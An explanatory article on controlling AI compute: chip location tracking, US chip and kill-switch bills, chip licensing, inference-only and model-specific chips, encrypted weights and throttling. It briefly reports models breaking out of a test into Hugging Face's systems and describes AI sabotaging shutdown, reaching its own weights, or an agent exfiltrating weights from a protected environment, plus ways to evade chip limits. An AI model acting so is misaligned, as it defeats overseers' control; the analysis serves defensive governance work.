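Nvidia sells a monitoring service that can locate chips but cannot shut them down. It announced the software in December 2025 as optional, and customers install it themselves. Nvidia stressed that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that, according to an Nvidia official, the location feature would measure communication delays with Nvidia's servers.

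The service, called Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available and free. A program on each server collects data on temperature, power, faults and usage and sends them to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia says the program can only read data, not change a server's settings. It also performs attestation, in which the GPU signs measurements of its own state with a certificate stored on the device, and a remote service compares them with the expected values, daily or on demand. Attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, gets only monitoring.

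Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the original version had a weakness, since operators could decline to take part. Nvidia has since made it harder to decline. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* that by early November 2026 Nvidia required computing providers in the region to enroll before they could become official partners, though it did not automatically receive every customer's location data. On November 30 the company announced that all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the service to show US auditors where their chips are.

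The service then covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Even if each GPU were as powerful as several H100s, together they would make up only a few percent of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. The service's users are also the customers least likely to be smuggling, since a smuggler would not buy through an official partnership if there were another way.

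### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 and said the technology for verifying a chip's location already existed. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* described this version as light regulation because it did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown and let some existing business practices count as security mechanisms.

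*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, under which a "chip security mechanism" could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections at the buyer's site would qualify. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the law took effect to impose the requirement. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that owners can prepare for an inspection they expect, and argues that inspectors should come at random or at very short notice. Her point is fair for any inspection regime, though signal checks are harder to prepare for because a server can send a request at any moment.

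The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Two weeks later, Nvidia decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, which supports Foster's account better than the association's.

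Eastland reported that in early December 2026 the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense act. The bill had not become law at that point, but it is likely to, because Congress has passed a defense act every year for half a century. The version she described would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

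It would not require an off-switch. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that if a chip turned up in a forbidden country, the authorities would know where it was but could not disable it. Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require operating licenses for advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its license before connecting. That would be the first US bill to require something close to offline licensing.

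### The "kill switch" bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on July 23, 2026. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order developers to do so.

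*What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, an Anadolu Agency explainer on the bill, lists the abilities it would require, including refusing new requests, blocking accounts, cutting a model's computing power and disabling single capabilities. Orders would have to be proportionate, so the department might restrict access before it demanded a full shutdown. It could act if, for instance, an AI system sabotaged an instruction to shut down or gained unauthorized access to its own weights, or if unintended AI conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company, not the government, would carry out the order, and officials could check afterward through audits and inspections.

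The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

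Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have applied to that incident, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers systems that a company offers to others.

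Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power fast enough to stop a cyberattack. He told the magazine Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that officials were far more likely to misuse it, and that companies might do the minimum the law required and then stop improving. His point about speed is a strong objection to government shutdown orders, but a weaker one to requiring companies to build the switch, because they can use it on their own initiative. OpenAI has changed its procedures in this direction. When its monitoring system raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

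A developer's off switch works only on the developer's own servers, so it cannot stop a stolen copy or an open-weight model on someone else's machine. A chip license could stop either one if the machine's chips had the mechanism, which is the main reason to want a license as well as a switch.

### Chips already sold

A lock built into new chips doesn't affect existing ones, so Petrie proposes a firmware update for those that have suitable security features. Governments could make the update compulsory, or require it for buying more chips or keeping a warranty. Owners would then prove by attestation that they had installed it and could no longer return to the earlier firmware.

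This would work on large cloud companies, which constantly buy new chips and cannot hide, but not on people who obtained their chips illegally, since they have no warranty to lose and good reason to avoid updates. Gomes cites a network, broken up by the US Justice Department, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Those chips are from the Hopper generation, for which Fleet Intelligence offers no attestation.

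If the world's stock of chips kept tripling every year and every new chip had a lock, chips without locks would make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. Their number, however, would fall only as they broke down or their owners scrapped them. If the stock tripled for two years before the first locked chip went on sale, the number without locks would rise from 20 million H100-equivalents, the total at the end of 2025, to 180 million. Governments that want the option of licensing chips in the 2030s therefore have a good reason to ask for the circuits now, even if they leave them inactive.

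The locks would also have to be close to universal. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips with operating licenses in 2024. According to Axios, it recognized that countries with access to advanced chips would need to coordinate so that all of them had the mechanism. Otherwise, buyers who disliked the locks would look for a supplier that didn't use them, and China's chipmakers would have a new selling point.

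### Control of the signing keys

Whoever obtains the regulator's private key can issue valid licenses for any chip, without touching the hardware. The manufacturer's key for signing firmware is just as sensitive in the 2024 design, because a thief could use it to sign firmware that lacks the lock, making it look genuine. Petrie recommends keeping keys in tamper-resistant devices, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign each license.

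His two designs differ in how well they would recover from the theft of a private key. In the firmware design, the public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer could replace it with an update. In the embedded design, the public key is built permanently into the circuits. This prevents anyone from swapping it for a false one, but if the matching private key leaked, the affected blocks could not be repaired and owners would have to replace the chips. Requiring several signatures is therefore much more important in the embedded design.

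Losing the keys is dangerous too. If someone destroyed every copy, the chips would shut off for good once their licenses expired. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each backup would also need guarding. A network failure could also keep new licenses from arriving, so he would make each license last for days to leave time to deliver new ones by satellite or even by hand.

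Requiring several signatures involves a choice between two risks. If there are *n* signers and a license needs *k* of them, a thief has to obtain *k* keys, but *n* − *k* + 1 signers can stop every chip by refusing. For nine signers:

| Signatures required | Keys a thief must obtain | Refusals that stop all chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 |

Petrie mentions two-thirds as a possible requirement, which is six of nine signers. Any four could then shut down every licensed chip in the world by refusing to sign. Supporters of a pause may see this as an advantage, but a country whose hospitals and banks run on those chips would judge it largely by who the four are.

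O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use hardware controls to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities, and they want firm rules on who may see the information and act on it. Offline licensing limits surveillance fairly well, because the regulator needs only a chip's number and proof of who owns it, and doesn't see the owner's data or models. It offers little protection against the suppression of legitimate activity, because a regulator can refuse a license for bad reasons as easily as for good ones, and cryptography can't solve that problem. Petrie would keep the decision away from chip manufacturers, who have commercial interests, but leaves open who should make it.

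Nvidia objects on security grounds. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," it wrote in a statement that Export Compliance Daily quoted. Petrie's mechanisms would not be secret, since outside experts could study the design, and they do not let anyone log in to a chip. But Nvidia is right that an off-switch adds another way to attack the chip's owner. Petrie accepts this and requires that nobody be able to exploit the blocks to stop legitimate use or leak data.

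Foreign buyers have to take such assurances on trust. According to TRT World, China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia over whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. Chips that need a license only the US government can sign would be much harder to sell abroad than chips with a location check. Buyers might accept them if their own government were one of the signers, but the United States could then no longer cut off chips alone, which is what its export controls are for.

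## Chips that run only approved models

A chip with a valid license can run or train any model. To restrict this, designers would have to tie hardware and models together more closely. They could make chips that are impractical for training, or chips that hold one finished model and can run nothing else. A developer could also encrypt its weights so that only machines it has approved can use them.

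### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause" in the training of frontier models. Factories would stop making chips that can train such models and make inference-only chips instead, so people could keep using existing models. William Fithian, whose estimate of the chips behind GPT-6 Astra appears above, is a co-author. He and the philosopher Wesley Holliday described the plan to Nautilus and wrote about it with the economist Barry Eichengreen in the Indian newspaper Mint.

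The pause would last about ten years and would go roughly as follows:

1. The United States and China agree to pause, and preferably other countries join them.
2. Governments register the existing training-capable chips and verify that nobody is training frontier models on them.
3. Chip factories switch to inference-only chips, under strict monitoring.
4. As the new chips arrive, governments phase out the old ones.
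5. Some training-capable chips may remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves", for declared and transparent research.

Until the new chips are available in large numbers, the pause would depend on registration and inspection. Fithian says the tools for verifying that a chip is not being used to train a model are still in development. In its first years, the hardwired pause would therefore have much the same weaknesses as the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

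The plan also assumes that both governments want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is doing so. Holliday says the working paper studies only that case, though he thinks a temporary American pause might interest China in an agreement. Fithian thinks that if either country openly refused, others could slow it down by withholding equipment, though this would be much harder than reaching an agreement. So far both governments have declined to slow AI through regulation. Another co-author, David Krueger, is a computer scientist who founded Evitable, a nonprofit that warns the public about AI. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) claims the pause would work "without trusting China". That fairly describes an agreement built on verification, but the plan still needs China's consent.

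Krueger says the new chips' sole purpose is to run approved models. Co-author Holliday describes them mainly as impractical for training, and adds that manufacturers could also set them up to run only models that have passed safety standards. A chip that can't train models but accepts any weights would still run a stolen model or one trained in secret. Requiring approval would prevent this, but somebody would have to keep the list of approved models and guard the key used to sign them.

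### What training does that inference does not

A language model consists of many layers, and most of the work in each layer is multiplying a table of weights, *W*, by a list of numbers, *x*, from the layer before. Inference repeats this one step. Training adds three more:

- **Forward pass:** *y = W × x*. The layer produces its output. Inference needs only this.
- **Passing the error back:** *error in x = Wᵀ × error in y*. After comparing the model's prediction with the correct answer, the chip works backward to find how much each layer's input contributed to the mistake. *Wᵀ* is the same table of weights with its rows and columns exchanged.
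- **Finding the gradient:** *G = error in y × xᵀ*. This gives the direction in which each weight should change. The chip has to have kept *x* from the forward pass.
- **Updating the weights:** *new W = W − step size × G*. The chip overwrites the weights with slightly different ones.

The two backward calculations take about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass and need far more memory. A common training setup stores about 16 bytes for every parameter: the weight, its gradient, a more precise copy of the weight, and two running averages that smooth the updates. For the 1.05 trillion parameters of Mistral Large 4, that comes to 16.8 TB, compared with 525 GB for the finished model at 4 bits. The saved values of *x* take additional memory.

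These calculations are difficult to forbid because the backward ones are also matrix multiplications, the operation that an inference chip has to do well. A designer can't simply leave out a "training circuit". Holliday told Nautilus that the chip would restrict certain operations that training needs, but he did not name them. A designer could restrict several things around the multiplication:

- **Changes to the weights.** The chip could hold its weights permanently, or load only weights that carry an approved signature.
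- **The order of operations.** Circuits that always move data forward through the layers cannot easily run the calculation in reverse.
- **Precision.** A single update often changes a weight by a tiny fraction. If the chip can store only 16 different values for each weight, which is all that 4 bits allow, most updates disappear in rounding.
- **Memory and links.** The chip could have too little writable memory for the saved values and gradients, and links too slow to exchange gradients with other chips.

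Low precision and scarce memory make training slower or less accurate, but skilled programmers can partly compensate for both. A signature check is stricter, but like a chip license, it depends on the chip's lock and the signing key staying secure.

### Could a large number of them train a model?

Holliday claims that even many inference-only chips together could not train a new frontier model efficiently. Some chips already sold for inference would not meet that standard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that people could probably repurpose some of them for training without much effort, and cites a blog post that demonstrates training on Inferentia, Amazon's inference chip. Others may be unsuitable for training because they perform operations in an inflexible order. The report rates making inference-only chips as moderately feasible and one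 to four years away, and warns that people would put substantial effort into getting around the limits.

Some current AI chips suit both training and inference. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips for high-volume inference, and also lists both as alternatives to GPUs for training frontier models. Manufacturers would therefore have to make the new chips deliberately bad at training, which no customer has asked for.

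A simple calculation suggests that a tenfold training slowdown in inference-only chips would be too small to stop a large company or a government, but a hundredfold one might be enough for a few years. If Astra took 100,000 ordinary chips to train, a million chips with a tenth of their training speed could train it in the same time. OpenAI alone had access to more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At a hundredth of the speed, it would take ten million chips, which is half of all the AI computing power sold by then.

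A programmer can also train a model without any backward pass by changing all the weights slightly at random, running the model before and after, and keeping the change if the answers improve. This needs only inference. But each trial tests only one random direction, and a model with a trillion parameters has a trillion independent directions. The ordinary method finds the best change to every weight with about three times the computation of one forward pass. The random method has some use for adjusting a finished model, but training a frontier model that way from the beginning looks hopeless. A chip that checked signatures would reject the altered weights anyway.

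A bigger worry is that a developer could combine many inference-only chips with a small hidden group of training-capable chips. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning after its initial training, the model attempts a task many times and the developer reinforces the successful attempts. Producing those attempts is inference, and it often takes up most of the computing time. The inference-only chips could do this work while the hidden chips update the model. If the inference-only chips accept any weights, the developer can load each new version onto them. If they run only approved models, the developer can only collect the approved model's best answers and train a hidden model on those. That can bring a weaker model close to the approved one, but it is a much less promising way to surpass it.

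So Holliday's claim is plausible for chips with permanent weights and for chips with a signature check that nobody has broken, but doubtful for chips merely optimized for inference. Even a perfect inference-only chip wouldn't stop all progress, because developers could still give existing models better tools and instructions, or let them work on a problem longer.

### Whether a pause could last ten years

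Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say in Mint that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite a rate at which the compute needed for training falls by two-thirds a year, which would make such a long pause hard to sustain. The table shows how many chips someone would need to match Astra in the same four to six months, starting from 100,000. The last column assumes the pause halves the pace of efficiency gains, so the same fall takes two years.

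| Years into the pause | Chips needed at the present pace | Chips needed at half the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 11,100 | 33,300 |
| 4 | 1,230 | 11,100 |
| 6 | 140 | 3,700 |
| 8 | 15 | 1,230 |
| 10 | 2 | 410 |

Matching Astra would give a cheater nothing that the public didn't already have, and a run ten times as large would take ten times as many chips. Progress in training methods might also slow by more than half, since researchers test new methods on the chips that the pause would remove. Still, at anything like the present pace, a few dozen hidden chips would be enough within the ten years. The hardwired pause therefore needs either a sharp slowdown in research on training methods or an almost complete count of the old chips.

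Krueger says the working paper's analysis suggests that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. If they missed 0.1 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 20,000 would remain. Those could repeat the Astra run in 20 to 30 months at today's efficiency, or in the original time after about a year and a half of efficiency gains at the present pace. Scher and colleagues are much less optimistic about finding small groups of chips.

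Inference-only chips do help with a problem that would affect a pause that covered only training. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement in which the United States and China stop frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so the later a country cheated, the faster it could catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time the other would have to notice and respond. Deterring cheating would require more and more monitoring, which would eventually cost more than the two countries were willing to pay. In the model, halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation going until about month 32, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is convincing. If all the added chips were useless for training, the time a cheater needed would shrink much more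 slowly.

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday also acknowledge that the two governments may lack the patience to keep cooperating. They add that a pause could turn the developers of today's best models into privileged monopolists, since no competitor could train a better one. Governments would then have to regulate those developers.

### A model built into the chip

One type of inference-only chip already exists. In February 2026, the Toronto startup Taalas introduced the HC1, a model-specific chip that contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The chip measures 815 square millimeters, and TSMC makes it with an older manufacturing process than today's leading AI chips use.

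*Hardwired*, an AI Central newsletter article on the company, describes the HC1's design. The factory builds the model's weights into the chip's circuits as read-only memory. According to the company's chief executive, a single transistor can store four bits and also do the multiplication that uses them. A smaller amount of writable memory holds the key-value cache and any adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that adjust a model's behavior without changing the original weights. The HC1 needs no HBM and almost no software.

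Taalas claims that its chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for one user while drawing about 200 watts, and says ten cards fit in an air-cooled server that draws 2,500 watts. AI Central reports that this is 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200 and eight to nine times as fast as Cerebras, which previously held the record for this model. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) gives the advantage over Nvidia's GPUs as about 48 times but doesn't specify which GPU. These comparisons depend on the competing chip and its settings.

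Three weeks after the launch, AI Central noted that nobody had published independent benchmarks, but it cited an evaluation in which the German technology outlet Heise questioned the quality of the chip's answers in anything more demanding than casual conversation. Taalas had compressed most of the weights to 3 bits, and the model performs worse than it does at higher precision on a GPU. A second chip, due in late 2026 or early 2027, uses a standard 4-bit format.

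On August 6, 2026, the chipmaker AMD announced that it would buy Taalas, according to Nexithon Technologies. The companies did not disclose the terms and expected to complete the sale in the fourth quarter if regulators approved. AMD's interest suggests there may be a commercial market for model-specific chips even without safety rules. The main obstacle is that developers release new models every few months, and a model-specific chip can't be updated to run them. Taalas says it can deliver chips about two months after receiving a new model's weights, because only two of the chip's roughly 100 layers have to change. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday point out that a pause on new frontier models would remove most of this obstacle.

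No one has yet shown that the method works for a frontier model. At the HC1's density, Mistral Large 4 would need about 130 chips and Kimi K3 about 350. Each chip would hold a different part of the model, so the factory would have to make a separate version of the two variable layers for each one. The chips would also have to pass results to one another quickly. AI Central calls this a categorically harder engineering problem than putting 8 billion parameters on one chip. Denser chips would reduce the number needed.

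### Copying, altering and recalling a built-in model

The HC1 stores the model's weights in the same circuits that do the calculations, so an operator can't disconnect the weights from the logic. This is the opposite of a design that separates logic from memory in hardware. Cutting the power stops the model, but the weights stay in the chip and work again when the power returns.

Merging logic and memory in one chip makes a model's weights harder to steal from a server. On a GPU server, the weights are a file loaded from storage onto the accelerator, and a thief with access to the right account can send that file anywhere. A model-specific chip already holds the weights, so as long as its designers provide no way to read them out, an intruder who controls the server can use the model but can't download it. Someone who has the chip could grind it down layer by layer and photograph the memory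 under an electron microscope, but this is slow, expensive work for a specialized laboratory. The chip company or the factory might be an easier target, because both need the weights to make the chip. A developer that now keeps its weights on its own servers would have to share them with at least one other company.

A fast chip also makes it easier to copy a model from its outputs. At 17,000 tokens per second, a single HC1 could produce nearly 1.5 billion tokens a day. Someone with training-capable chips could use those outputs to train an imitation of the model without seeing its weights.

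Neither an attacker nor the model itself can overwrite permanent weights, so nobody can add a hidden behavior to them after manufacture. But the HC1 accepts adapters, which can change how a model behaves, including whether it refuses dangerous requests. Gomes cites a retraining experiment that suggests such a change might be cheap. A chip designed for safety would have to omit adapters or accept only signed ones. Omitting them would leave developers no way to correct a fault without replacing the chip.

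Recalling a model that is built into chips means recalling the chips. A developer can replace a model on its own servers within hours, but it can't delete weights from chips it has sold. If a model turned out to be dangerous two years after release, the chips would keep running it until their owners gave them up or destroyed them. A built-in license like Petrie's could stop the chips remotely. It would suit model-specific chips well, since the regulator would know exactly which model it was disabling. Without a license, the model would be about as hard to recall as an open-weight model, except that the number of copies couldn't grow after the factory stopped making the chips.

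A model-specific chip doesn't restrict the use of Llama 3.1 8B, because anyone can download the model. AI Central notes that a compressed version runs, slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer the size of a credit card. Such a chip works as a safeguard only if people can't get the weights anywhere else.

A chip can train models even when its memory is right beside its logic. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 GB of memory next to its processors, and it can train models because it loads weights as software. The HC1 can't train because its weights are permanent.

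### Weights that only approved machines can use

Developers who don't want to build a model into permanent circuits can encrypt its weights and release the key only to machines they trust. This uses confidential computing, in which hardware protects data from the machine's owner while a program is using it. Recent server processors and Nvidia GPUs can both create the protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and cloud companies already rent out servers with this feature.

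Loading an encrypted model works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, keeps the key on its own server, and sends the encrypted file to the machine that will run the model. The file is useless without the key.
2. The machine starts a protected environment. The hardware records a fingerprint of the software inside, and the environment creates a pair of keys for this session, one public and one private.
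3. The developer's server sends a random number. The processor and the GPU return signed reports containing that number, the fingerprint and the session's public key. Because of the random number, this attestation is valid only once.
4. The developer's server checks that the signatures come from genuine chips, that their firmware is up to date and that the software is exactly the approved version.
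5. If everything matches, the server encrypts the weights' key with the session's public key. Only the protected environment has the private key that can open it.
6. The environment decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted connection. They remain there until the session ends.

A thief who copies the file from storage or intercepts it on the network can't use it without the key. The machine must request the key again each time it restarts, and the developer can refuse. As with offline licensing, a refusal doesn't stop a machine that is already running. The developer could end sessions sooner by having the approved software shut down unless it receives regular renewals.

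Confidential computing slows large models only slightly. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, compared inference with and without this protection and found that it slowed most typical requests by less than 7%, and by close to zero for larger models and longer texts. The GPU still calculates at almost full speed, and most of the delay comes from encrypting data as it moves between the CPU and the GPU. A large model spends more time calculating for each byte it exchanges with the CPU, so the delay is a smaller share of the total time. The models tested were far smaller than current frontier models, which also send a great deal of data between GPUs. Nvidia claims that its newer Blackwell generation encrypts those links in hardware and runs at nearly the same speed with protection as without.

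Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated some protected-hardware designs. Nvidia's stated threat model covers software attacks and simple physical ones, such as listening in on the connection between CPU and GPU, but excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. Excluding denial of service matters little for a fail-safe, because such an attack only stops the model. The exclusion of sophisticated physical attacks is more serious, because a developer that sends its weights to a data center abroad may be worried specifically about the data center's owners, who have plenty of time to work on the equipment.

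Ma and Forzani extend their criticism of chip licensing to trusted execution environments, which are also designed to keep out unauthorized people. The hardware treats a frontier model inside the environment as the approved program and shields it from interference. If the model is an agent that can run commands in the same environment, it may be able to reach its own decrypted weights and send them out. Running the agent's commands on another machine would reduce this risk.

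The protected environment can also hide misuse, because a cloud company can't see what its customer's model is doing inside it. Any monitoring therefore has to be part of the approved software. A regulator could require a monitor as a condition of approval, and attestation would then prove that the monitor was present.

Encrypting a model's weights limits which machines can run it, but those machines can still run any unencrypted model. A signature check in the chip keeps unapproved models off that chip without stopping an approved model from running elsewhere. A government that wanted to confine dangerous models to supervised machines would need both encryption and signature checks.

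### Networks that need a key to work

Anyone who extracts decrypted weights from memory has the whole model. An older idea was to train a network so that its weights give correct answers only on hardware that contains a secret key. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020) proposed this in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* so that companies could publish a model and still control who used it.

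A neural network is made up of small units. Each adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function, *f*, to the total. In the keyed version, a secret bit for each unit determines whether the hardware reverses the sign of the total first:

output = *f*(*s* × total), where *s* is +1 or −1 depending on the key

The developer trains the network with these reversals in place, so the weights depend on them. An authorized chip has the key in its circuits and applies the same reversals. On any other chip, the units that should reverse their total pass it on with the wrong sign, and the errors multiply from layer to layer.

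In tests on image-recognition networks, accuracy without the key fell by between 73.22 and 80.17 percentage points. The benchmarks had ten categories, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time, and the networks were close to useless. The study also reported that the protection held up in a test where an attacker retrained the network on some of his own data.

A good cipher reveals nothing to someone whose key is 99% correct, but a keyed network with 99% of its signs correct may still work fairly well. An attacker who has some test questions can exploit this weakness by changing one bit of the key at a time and checking whether the answers improve. The stolen file also contains nearly everything that was expensive to learn. Reversing the sign of a unit's total has the same effect as reversing the signs of all its weights, so for each unit the attacker has thousands of weights and lacks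 only one sign.

The same arithmetic lets the developer make a version of the model for a new key by changing signs, without retraining. Each chip could have its own key and its own version of the model, so a key stolen from one chip would not work with another chip's file. The stolen key would still unlock its own chip's file, and the thief could then run the unlocked model on any hardware. These results are for small image networks from 2020. A modern language model has a different structure and many more units, so the figures can't be assumed to apply to it.

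### Counting copies

If weights work only on particular hardware, a regulator can also limit how many copies of a model exist. Suppose a government approves 1,000 copies of a frontier model. With encrypted weights, the developer's key server would release the key to no more than 1,000 machines at a time and keep a log for inspectors. With model-specific chips, the factory would make 1,000 sets, and an inspector could count them and check the total against the factory's records, as governments do with other controlled goods.

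The physical count is more trustworthy than a key server's log. The log records how often the server released the key, but a thief who extracts the decrypted weights once can make as many copies outside the system as he has hardware for. To add one copy of a model like Mistral Large 4 at the HC1's density, a cheater would need about 130 more chips from a factory that inspectors are watching. Where the chips in a set handle successive layers, confiscating one chip would disable the whole copy.

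The number of copies is a poor measure of how much work they do, however. A GPU server can answer many users at once from a single set of weights. If the HC1's advertised speed is accurate, one copy of its small model produces as much text in an hour as a person reading ten tokens per second could read in about ten weeks without a break. A developer restricted to 1,000 copies could also buy faster hardware to run them. A cap on copies would therefore need to be combined with a cap on each copy's speed or total token output.

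## Slowing chips and limiting how many can work together

Engineers could build a speed cap into the chip itself. In July 2026, Ma and Forzani and two Princeton colleagues, Lauren Malek and David Wentzlaff, published a design for throttling, which slows a chip by restricting one of its resources. They designed it for an operator who suspects a model of causing harm but isn't sure. Shutting down the chip would stop everyone's work on it, so the operator might hesitate to do that on weak evidence but be willing to halve the model's speed while investigating.

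### Four controls on the chip's memory

A GPU contains many small processors, or cores. Each core has a little memory of its own, called shared memory because all the calculations on that core share it. The cores also have a larger common store, the second-level (L2) cache, which keeps copies of recently used data from HBM. Weights travel from HBM to the L2 cache, then across a network on the chip to the cores. The Princeton design restricts this route in four places:

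- **L2 size.** The cache has 16 sections, called ways, and the control stops new data from entering some of them. In prefill, the cores use the same data for many tokens, and with a smaller cache they have to fetch it from HBM again. Decode reuses little data, so it hardly needs the space.
- **L2 latency.** The control delays each request to the cache by a set number of clock cycles. During decode the cores have little else to do while they wait, but during prefill they can work on other tokens.
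- **L2 bandwidth.** The cache may send only one response every few cycles. This mainly affects prefill, which needs a constant stream of data to keep the arithmetic circuits busy.
- **Shared-memory access rate.** A core can normally read 32 banks of its shared memory at once, and the control reduces this to as few as four. Prefill suffers most here too, because it already uses nearly the full rate.

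All four adapt mechanisms that chip designers already use for other purposes. Intel's server processors, for example, can restrict a program to part of the cache so that it doesn't crowd out more important programs. Familiar mechanisms are easier to check for errors, and manufacturers may be more willing to adopt them.

### Results of the simulation

Nobody has built a chip with these controls, so Ma and Forzani's team simulated an Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU introduced in 2020, cycle by cycle. The simulated chip ran kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's matrix multiplications and other main operations, in the sizes that DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B use. The team then cut each resource in steps to one-eighth of its normal level, or raised the delay to eight times normal.

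| Control at its strongest setting | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode | Added flip-flops | Time to settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | about 57 microseconds |
| L2 latency | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | no clear figure |
| L2 bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 3.5 to 5 microseconds |
| Shared-memory access rate | 63% | 17% | 0 | about 3.5 microseconds |

An 80% loss of speed means the same work takes five times as long. The four controls together need 26,200 flip-flops, which are circuits that each store one bit. That amounts to fewer than a million transistors on a chip that has tens of billions. The count leaves out circuits that store nothing, which is why the shared-memory control appears to add no hardware.

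The settling time is how long prefill takes to reach a steady lower speed after the cut. It ranges from about 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, or 3.5 to 57 microseconds at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles per second. The paper gives the longer time as about 50 milliseconds, which is nearly a thousand times too long. Reducing the L2 size takes longest because data already in the blocked ways stays usable until other data replaces it. Even so, this control would settle well within the millisecond that a server generating 1,000 tokens per second for one user takes to produce each token.

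The team rejected six other controls. Slowing the clock of the on-chip network cut prefill speed by 87%, more than any of the chosen controls, but it slows every program on the chip. Another way of shrinking the L2 cache was erratic, since larger cuts sometimes had less effect than smaller ones.

### Combined controls, whole models and other programs

Restricting two resources at once usually slows a chip less than the separate effects would suggest. Ma and Forzani set each control to the level that halves speed on its own. If the controls acted independently, any two together would leave a quarter of the original speed. Most pairs left more, because once one resource is the bottleneck, restricting another matters less. Ma and Forzani highlight a few pairs that left less than a quarter, such as a smaller L2 cache with slower HBM during prefill. All of these pairs restrict HBM in some way,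 but none of the four chosen controls does.

To estimate the effect on whole models, the team added up the simulated times of the five main operations in a model's layers. For all three models, the totals followed the same pattern as the individual kernels. The estimate covers only one chip and leaves out the data exchange between chips that a frontier model needs.

Long conversations may weaken the control's effect on decode. Attention, the operation that reads the key-value cache, is much less sensitive to L2 latency than the rest of decode, and its running time grows in proportion to the cache. It took only a small share of the time in the simulation, where the cache held 2,048 tokens on average and never more than 4,096. At 100,000 tokens, which is not unusual for an agent, attention would take about 50 times as long as at the simulated average, and the L2 delay would affect a much smaller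 share of total decode time.

Batching, in which a server processes many users' tokens together, also changes which control works. In a test on one matrix multiplication, the L2 delay worked well on small batches, but the three prefill controls became the effective ones between 512 and 1,024 tokens. An operator who throttled only decode could therefore lose much of the slowdown on a busy server, so a reliable throttle would need both kinds of control.

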